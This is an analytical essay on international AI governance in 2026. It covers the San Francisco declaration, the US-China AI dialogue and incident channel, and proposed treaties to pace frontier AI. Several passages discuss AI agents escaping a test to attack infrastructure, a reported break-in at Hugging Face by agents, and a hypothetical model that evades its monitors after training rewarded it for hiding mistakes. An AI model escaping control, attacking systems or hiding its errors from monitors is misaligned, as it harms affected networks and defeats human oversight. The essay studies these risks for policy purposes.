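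No article of the San Francisco declaration requires anyone to test a model, report an incident or limit an ability. The text mentions misuse once, next to unauthorised transfer. An editorial in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, presented the declaration as part of a wider effort to regulate AI, along with a separate declaration on protecting children that the country had signed in Paris. But the San Francisco signatories worry mainly about who else might get the technology, whereas the signatories of the Paris call for AI safety and security worry about what an advanced model might do, even in the hands of the company that built it.

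Those aims do overlap in one area, the protection of model weights. A limit on development would fail if somebody could steal a model's weights and keep improving it. Protecting weights was also where companies scored worst in the audit of their White House commitments. The declaration could therefore make a later safety agreement more secure, but it could also make China less willing to join one.

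The declaration doesn't name China, but Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* describes it as written "with China in mind". The American government published a rule the same day to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was a shared asset of humanity and that countries shouldn't form exclusive groups (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

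No government signed both the Paris call and the San Francisco Declaration when they first opened. The Netherlands might end up signing both, because an American official expected it to join the San Francisco group the following week, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had already signed both the declaration and the September call for an international institution. Middle powers can therefore support both kinds of agreement, but the United States has signed only the one about protecting technology.

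### Whether middle powers have leverage

Middle powers are countries other than the United States and China with enough market, talent or supply-chain weight to matter. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an essay in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before release. These governments would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and agree on red lines in time for the Geneva summit.

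Together, those economies produce a little under 30% of the world's output, slightly more than the United States does. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and gets 30% of it, or $15 billion, from the coalition. Even if it kept only half of that after paying to serve those customers, it would lose $7.5 billion a year by leaving. Anthropic's contract with Accenture for outside evaluation costs far less, at $200 million a year. So the coalition could probably get its tests without help from the US or Chinese government.

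A limit on pace is different because a slower schedule could let rivals take the developer's sales. If the developer expected to lose more than 30% of its worldwide sales this way, it would do better to give up the coalition's customers. The risk would be smaller if its rivals also wanted those customers and so had to accept the same limit. But a Chinese developer with most of its customers at home, or a government laboratory with no customers, could carry on without slowing down.

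The coalition would also have to stay together, though each member would be tempted to admit a banned model if that gave its companies an advantage over those in neighboring countries. Uppsala University (2026) describes the underlying dilemma for mid-sized economies. If they adopt foreign frontier AI, they depend on the countries that control it, which could restrict the service or withhold the best abilities. If they limit adoption, they risk falling behind economically and militarily.

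The US government has already shown how real that dependence is. In June 2026, days before a G7 summit in France, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its latest models offline to comply with export controls, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. Macron welcomed the recognition that the models could be dangerous but called the move "strictly nationalist". A threat to exclude an American model is weaker if the US government can withdraw the model first. The US government could also respond to a market ban with tariffs.

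Uppsala University's memo suggests that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build their own competitive AI models. This would reduce their dependence and make a market ban easier to bear. It would also add another developer to the race, which usually makes a disaster more likely in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The partners could offset some of that danger by accepting strict limits on their project, but they would then have trouble catching up.

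Some middle powers have more control over AI hardware than over AI models. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Their governments could in principle demand safety tests in return for supplies. But both rely on American protection and technology, and the United States is asking them to use this leverage against China. They would need an unusually strong reason to use it against American developers.

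An international agency would face similar limits if it began without the United States and China. It could publish standards and test any open-weight model, including Chinese ones, without permission. It could receive warnings directly from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as long as American law allowed them to share the details. But it couldn't enter a data centre in either country without that government's consent, and the UN Security Council couldn't force either country to cooperate because both have a veto.

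Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. Inspectors from all other countries, working within their own borders, could therefore have covered only about a tenth of that computing power.

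## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The other nine-tenths of that computing power was in the United States and China. Their governments have agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. According to an American official, they have also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have not agreed to limit which models anyone trains or how quickly.

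The United States and China don't appear to have signed anything on AI. After each meeting, the two governments publish separate accounts, and officials add details in interviews. Matching accounts are the best evidence of an agreement, because either government can easily disown something that only the other described.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | Officials discussed risks | Separate summaries |
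| **Lima, November 2024** | People should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' summaries |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | The two governments would start a dialogue on AI | Confirmation by China's foreign ministry |
| **Washington, September 2026** | A dialogue and an incident channel | Separate texts with similar wording |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | More coordination on safety, and human involvement in major military decisions | A Chinese summary for the first, an American official's interview for the second |

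### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology.

That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The promise was easy to make, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. It included no means of verification and did not limit AI development. But both governments published it, which makes it firmer than some of what followed.

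After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that he and Xi Jinping had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would begin a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). In the view of Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the visit gave AI a more pragmatic place in US-China relations. American specialists were more guarded. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by the Stanford forum DigiChina, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

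The two governments decided to talk two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, so the companies' restraint can't explain that decision. The July incidents may still have influenced what the governments discussed.

The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that a separate session was expected before Xi's visit to Washington. Officials instead discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led the American side. This arrangement gives AI the attention of officials with direct access to both presidents, but it also exposes the talks to unrelated disputes. In August 2022, for example, China suspended climate talks with the United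 States because a senior American politician had visited Taiwan.

### The two texts of September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the American account as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh.

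| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Terminology** | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

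The texts match on everything of substance, so both governments almost certainly accepted the dialogue and the channel. They differ on what to call AI. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, but the Chinese text kept using "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so its use of the term doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating about AI far beyond human ability. Using different names does no harm in a dialogue, but a limit on development would need a single definition, in both languages, of the models it covered.

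Neither passage on AI mentions the pace of development, the training of models or loss of control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What an incident channel does

An incident channel lets one government warn the other quickly when an AI system causes serious harm or is about to. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

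Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American company and break into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might think that the US government had ordered it. American officials could use the channel to explain that the agents had escaped, identify the servers they were using and help to block them. China would then have less reason to retaliate.

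This works only if Chinese officials believe the explanation. A government that had ordered the attack would also want to call it an accident. The caller would therefore need evidence, such as records of what the agents did, and the company might consider those records secret.

American officials would also have to know about the escape. No federal law requires frontier developers to report one. New York will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027, but that could be far too slow for a warning during an attack.

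Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The published fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover agents that nobody can control, as well as the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government, Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports. But the governments haven't said publicly:

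- how serious an incident must be before either side uses the channel
- whether a warning is compulsory, and how soon it must come
- which office in each capital will answer, and whether its staff will include technical experts
- whether companies can send warnings themselves
- what the receiving government may do with the information

The channel may not be working yet. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to "explore" a way for the two countries to notify each other, which is more tentative than the September texts.

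A working line can also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. This problem is still on the agenda. According to Xinhua's list, the two militaries want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### What officials said about Shenzhen

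Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

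Sharing test methods would be a useful start, because China took no part in the joint tests run by other countries' AI safety institutes. In those tests, the institutes found that small differences in method could change the results.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and discussed AI, trade and Iran. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. It is unclear whether specialists exchanged any methods in Shenzhen.

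The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had made a more specific agreement, that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to a much wider range of operations. But the evidence for it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese summary mentions human control of AI but no military limits.

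It is also unclear whether the military understanding requires a commander to approve every strike, or would allow a commander to approve one large operation and let drones choose the targets. Centrum.cz raises this question, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. That command would still have a large role if commanders only had to approve whole operations.

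Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. He said China's armed forces want AI to act faster than their opponents. A person with only seconds to approve a recommendation may have little real control over it.

Trump himself described a third result, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI. But he added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Frudd reports that Trump later spoke of "joint guardrails" and of "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Neither government seems to have published a text that defines these terms. Trump's remarks are best read as a sign that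 he is willing to discuss rules with Xi, since developers have no rules to follow yet.

### What each government objects to

Before the September summit, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi replied more cautiously that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI's development under human control.

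In his APEC speech in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said people had to watch its "bad elements". He opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, VOA reports. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his interest in moderate regulations, unless he mainly objects to international bodies and would accept a few rules agreed directly with Xi.

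Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supports dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, by contrast, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology. China has also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization. The two governments can share warnings despite this disagreement, but the disagreement would be a serious problem if they tried to decide who should inspect a developer.

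In his September essay, Amodei asked American companies to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips from China. China's commerce ministry objected to the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) also reports the views of three researchers interviewed by the state-run newspaper Global Times.

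The technology commentator Xiang Ligang made the most substantial criticism, saying that Amodei accepts that pacing would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to slow China down first and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

The ministry was wrong to treat one executive's essay as evidence of American policy, especially since Trump had rejected much of what Amodei wanted. But Xiang's criticism doesn't depend on that mistake. A government that expects its bargaining position to get worse has reason to distrust an offer to negotiate later. None of these objections is to pacing itself, so they don't rule out a plan that treats the two countries more equally.

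Chinese commentators have also been suspicious of the dialogue. Asia Times (2026) reports that some said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Such mistrust can make even a useful safety proposal look like a trick.

### The dispute over export controls

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Supporters say this gives American developers enough of a lead to proceed with some caution. Critics reply that an agreement on the pace of development would need trust, and that China won't trust a country trying to hold it back.

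A Chinese company that the controls stopped from buying a chip could still rent time on one in a data centre outside China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules to restrict this remote access. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and on 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures.

In September, Amodei asked for limits on remote access. By the end of November, the administration had acted on one of his requests for restricting China, but the federal limits he wanted on American developers didn't exist. There is no evidence here that his essay caused the new rules, but the order of events fits Xiang's criticism.

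The argument for a lead depends on the United States being willing to give up some of it by slowing down, but Bessent describes the lead as something to protect. He told CNBC that "we must stay ahead" and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to remain at the frontier. Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". On that view, export controls make the country safer by helping it move faster than China, so they give it no reason to slow down.

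The evidence on trust is also mixed. Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome two days after the new rules came out, and the Chinese account of their meeting didn't mention chips. Export controls evidently haven't stopped the two governments from talking. But talks demand little of either side, and neither appears to have asked the other to open its data centres. Such a request would test the critics' argument much better.

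China has ways to retaliate. It suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that suspension was due to expire in late November. The wider trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027. An economist at the bank Natixis told The Straits Times that China needs to stop export controls from escalating, and that new limits on its rare earth exports would destroy the truce.

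The controls may also become less effective over time. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that China can buy the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip, under licence but has ordered few. Bessent thinks China is trying to build its own chip industry and is probably many years behind. Chinese commentators say that more restrictions will only speed up that effort. If they are right, the United States is using up leverage that it might later want to trade for safety commitments. Neither of the September texts links chip controls to safety commitments.

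### Proposals that went further

Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, set out its goals for them in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It didn't expect a treaty. It wanted the United States to begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and then ask whether China was open to pacing. It also proposed five results for the talks.

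| Proposal | Public result by the end of November |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed, without published rules |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing | None |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue with a date, but no mention of pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None |
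| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control and pacing | Separate texts that mention neither |

The governments accepted the least demanding proposal. The lack of a definition is probably the biggest gap, because a definition would help settle what the channel is for and when to slow down. The idea of defining this also had some support in China. In early September, the state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that talks should start by separating genuine security threats from competition over technology. Many observers took the post as stating Beijing's conditions.

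CCTV's second condition was that any rules must bind American companies equally. The think tank argues that the United States has mostly met it, citing investigations of OpenAI by state officials and an Illinois law that will require outside audits from January 2028. That assessment is too generous, because the audits are more than a year away and the federal framework for reviewing models was still secret in September. Washington did force Anthropic to withdraw models in June, but it used export controls, so the action does little to address a Chinese complaint about those controls.

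The proposal to publish safety research is unusual because it could help even if China published nothing in return. Chinese developers could use American methods to make their own models safer, and people elsewhere would benefit. But methods for making a model follow instructions also make it a better product, so companies may want to keep some of them secret, and the two governments would have to decide which research to release.

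Bessent had ruled out a pause on 8 September, saying "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank points out that this reason could disappear if China agreed to cooperate. It could equally be an excuse, and only a serious offer from China would show whether it is. The US government's idea before the talks was for American and Chinese developers to "police themselves" and share information about AI-related cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report that the think tank cites.

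### Before the G20 in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They confirmed the plan in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Neither government appears to have announced an AI agreement for the meeting.

The G20 is unlikely to limit AI development while the United States chairs it. At a meeting of its innovation ministers in September, the American hosts introduced the "Carolina Principles", which would reserve new regulation for novel issues. The United States has also asked the group not to govern AI.

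The two presidents have more room to act bilaterally. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the test of their earlier agreements is whether officials can turn them into working arrangements. For the incident channel, officials could begin by publishing a definition of an incident and naming an office in each capital to take calls.

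## Proposed agreements to limit the pace of AI development

While the two governments have only held talks and issued warnings, researchers have drafted several agreements that would limit AI development. The drafts address the same five questions differently. Some researchers also expect states to use threats to restrain each other without any agreement.

| Design | What it limits | Who must join | What starts it | Who enforces it | How it ends |
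|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional agreement** | Specified risky steps in development | The United States and China | Warning signs chosen in advance | Governments, by making cheating costly | Safeguards catch up |
| **Ceiling on training compute** | Large training runs and some research | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | The treaty takes effect | A council led by the two countries | Scientists know how to build superintelligence safely |
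| **Hardwired pause** | Production of chips that can train models | The United States and China, and preferably others | The treaty takes effect | Governments that control the chip supply | After about ten years |
| **Joint project** | Frontier development outside one shared laboratory | Every country with frontier developers | The laboratory opens | The member governments | No fixed end |
| **Deterrence by sabotage** | Projects that could give one state dominance | Nobody | A rival feels threatened | Rivals, by sabotage | No agreed end |

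### Limits that start at a warning sign

In a conditional agreement, governments decide now what would make them slow AI development later. Wagman (2026) proposes one in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the money-laundering watchdog. She doesn't expect the United States and China to agree about censorship or military AI, but neither would benefit from losing control of a system that could copy itself, build its own successor or help someone make a biological weapon.

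Wagman's warning signs include a rapid rise in research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in compute use. If the signs show that models are approaching a dangerous ability faster than safeguards can keep up, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work before models reach it.

This design is easier to accept than a fixed speed limit, because someone who thinks the signs will never appear expects to give up nothing by signing. IFP hopes its thresholds for automated research will have the same effect, although it wrote them for American policy, not a treaty. It also wants any measures governments take now to be worthwhile even if automated research proves harmless, and to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. On whether to go further, Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP write in *23 low-regret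 recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the plan, that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides".

A conditional agreement depends on reliable warning signs. There is no standard way to measure how much research AI does, and a company could stay below a threshold by having a person approve each step. Using several signs would make evasion harder, since a company that disguised its automation might still have to explain a jump in its compute use.

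### From warning sign to resumed training

The following scenario combines Wagman's signs with the five steps that Alaga and Schuett proposed for companies. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to restrict any developer that meets two conditions: AI leads more than half of the developer's research, and its newest model gets past its monitors in more than 1% of tests. The developer would have to stop using that model to build a successor and could not start a larger training run.

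1. *Warning.* Evaluators at an American company find that AI leads 55% of its research and that its new model gets past the monitors in 3% of tests. The company tells the US government, which tells Beijing within two days.
2. *Pause.* The company stops both activities but continues to sell its existing models. It moves the spare computing power to safety research and to serving customers.
3. *Notice.* Other developers in both countries check their own models. One American rival has also crossed the line and stops. The leading Chinese developer is six months behind and still below the line, so it carries on.
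4. *Repair.* Engineers find that one training exercise rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes. After they retrain it, the model gets past the monitors in 0.2% of tests.
5. *Return.* Specialists from both countries repeat the tests. The company uses the model for research under close supervision for a month, then starts the larger run.

If this takes four months, the Chinese developer could reduce the six-month gap to two. If it takes longer than six months, the Chinese developer would also reach the line and have to stop. The American company could lose its whole lead, but a rival that kept to the agreement could not pass it. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the other developers also pause related work once they hear of a failure, which would preserve the lead. The Chinese government would have to hold back its own companies because of a fault in an American model, and it might well refuse.

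Restarting development after a pause is the hardest step to design. If the American and Chinese governments both have to approve the restart, China can keep an American company paused by refusing. If the pause expires after 90 days unless both governments renew it, a company can wait for it to end without fixing anything. Allowing a restart once a company meets a test result set in advance would avoid both problems, but the AI safety institutes found in joint exercises that small differences in method can change a result.

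### Ceilings on training compute

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a ceiling on training compute because it doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a particular model is. Officials can count operations and act before a model exists, whereas tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. The paper's "Compute Pause Button" would combine limits built into chips, registers of chip ownership, and controls on exports and production.

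The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Its draft divides training runs into three groups:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans them.
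- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers can do as they like.

The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes "systemic risk", and a hundredth of California's threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would prohibit training another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

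Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. If each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore do little frontier training at present.

Better training methods would gradually make these limits less effective. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep abilities where they are, the ban would have to start at about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after four years and 4 × 10^21 after five. The five-year figure is below the level at which monitoring begins. Home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train models with the abilities the ban is meant to prevent. Al Ramiah and colleagues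 would have experts lower the ceiling whenever a new model used less compute to match an older one. MIRI would also ban research into better methods. It thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. Such a ban would severely restrict science, but without it a ceiling would probably be effective for only a few years.

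The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which could admit other powers. If a country broke the rules, they would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt its project. The limits would last until researchers had a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and agreed on what worked. MIRI thinks this could take decades.

The draft dates from November 2025 and assumes that existing models are safe enough to run. *The Closing Window* (2026), which describes similar rules, explains that if a model is dangerous merely to run, inspectors have to monitor how people use it as well as what they train, even on small clusters, and that may be prohibitively difficult. MIRI counts any model that can substantially automate AI research as dangerous to run. Anthropic says its models were leading 26% of its research by August 2026,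 so the draft may already need stricter rules. This is also a reason not to wait for warning signs, since an agreement would be harder to enforce once models are dangerous to run.

A country could openly leave a treaty pausing AI development and, since it would still have its chips, start a large training run soon afterwards. *AI Breakout Time* proposes a pause designed to address this danger. In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen that time from two or three months to about a year, mainly by limiting centrifuges and uranium stocks. An AI agreement could similarly limit whatever makes a quick restart possible, giving other countries time to respond. *AI Breakout Time* attributes the Iran deal's collapse to politics rather than to this mechanism. That is fair, but the United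 States left the deal in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, so Chinese negotiators would have reason to worry that it might leave an AI agreement too.

### The hardwired pause

Changing the chips would make a quick restart much harder. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired" pause. Nautilus interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

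Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question. Training also involves working backwards through the model after each batch of examples to adjust its weights. The new chips would restrict the operations that training needs, and governments could set them to run only approved models. Some would have a single model's weights built into their circuits. Until there were enough of the new chips, governments would register the old ones and check that nobody was using them for training. They would then phase the old chips out.

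The plan is more feasible because frontier training needs so much hardware. Fithian says OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Krueger (2026) writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that he and his co-authors found governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. Fithian points out that businesses leave records when they buy such expensive equipment and claim tax relief on it.

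Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips and governments miss 0.1% of them. A group that secretly controlled all 20,000 missing chips would need 20 to 30 months to repeat Astra's training. But if training became three times as efficient each year, a run that began two years later would take only two or three months. The missing chips are therefore a small problem only while research on training methods is slow. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge this in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, where they say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

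The English version of their article, in Mint, lists other difficulties. The companies whose models were already approved could become monopolists unless governments regulated them. Leaders in Washington and Beijing might also lack the patience to cooperate for so long. To let some research continue, countries could set up internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use the old kind of chip for openly declared work. A model built into a chip is also hard to correct if engineers later discover a dangerous fault.

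Each of the two countries would have to want a pause if it could confirm that the other had paused too, but they wouldn't have to trust each other. Once the old chips were gone, a country that quit would have to rebuild its stock before it could train a frontier model. Until the old chips were gone, the plan would depend on inspectors, much as MIRI's treaty does, and Fithian says the inspectors' tools are not yet ready. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

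### One shared laboratory

Countries could also end the race by building frontier AI together. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one secure international laboratory with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Governments would ban such work everywhere else. MIRI's draft treaty includes a cautious, globally monitored joint project among the possible conditions for eventually lifting its limits.

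In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers cut corners to beat each other, so a single team would have no reason to do so. A joint project could take as long as it needed. Its members would share whatever it produced, which would address a fear that a simple ban leaves in place, that one country will control superintelligence when somebody eventually builds it.

The United States and China already belong to one large joint project, the ITER fusion reactor in France, along with the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The members signed the agreement in 2006 and share the results. But ITER was once due to begin experiments in 2016, and a 2024 plan has research starting in 2034. Its members also had no fusion industries to give up, whereas a joint AI project would require American companies to hand over their most valuable secrets and China to accept that it was entering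 the project behind the United States.

A joint laboratory could also make cheating easier. Scientists from every member country would learn the best methods, and a government that left the project would keep that knowledge. Spreading data centres among the members, as Acheson and Lilienthal's committee had planned for nuclear plants, wouldn't prevent this. A joint project therefore needs a ban on rival projects, and a way to check compliance, as much as the other designs do.

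### Sabotage instead of agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states might restrain each other without a signed agreement. A state that thought a rival was about to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. If every state expected this, none would try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

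In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that mutual threats of sabotage would remain a stable way to limit AI development. States would need to be able to monitor and damage each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival government's spies in. Training runs that need many thousands of chips are fairly easy to find and attack, but that could change. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war as high under sabotage and low under an agreed halt. These ratings are their own judgement, and they work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt.

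Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the great powers are already in the situation their strategy describes, and can only choose whether to manage it. They suggest building data centres far from cities, making clear which projects would provoke an attack, and allowing some inspections to prevent mistakes. These are sensible precautions, but two states that agreed on red lines and inspections would already have much of a treaty.

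Recursive self-improvement makes a red line harder to draw. A company might use the same data centre to serve customers and to automate research, and the share of automated research may rise gradually, leaving no obvious moment to attack. A rival could wait too long or act too early and bomb an ordinary business. Members of MIRI's proposed treaty would also threaten to disrupt forbidden projects as a last resort, but they would know the rule beforehand and try sanctions first.

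### Whether to pause before negotiating

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Lifland thinks it should resume only if talks fail and China seems determined to race, and expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

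He also thinks the measures now under discussion are too small. Using a model, his team estimates that the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei wants in American law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. They estimate that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. These estimates are very uncertain, but delaying one stage of the work plausibly slows overall progress by much less than the length of the delay.

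The United States might be able to pause alone for longer than its lead implies, because Chinese developers would have less American work to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. It concludes that limits on compute or automated research would use up some of the lead, but probably not all.

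*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a leader with a six-month lead could pause for about 12 months before its rival overtook it. The model assumes that the rival needs 12 months to catch up, so this result doesn't independently support ChinaTalk's figure. Both figures are far shorter than the years that Lifland thinks necessary. A pause by one country could give negotiators some time but weaken that country's bargaining power somewhat.

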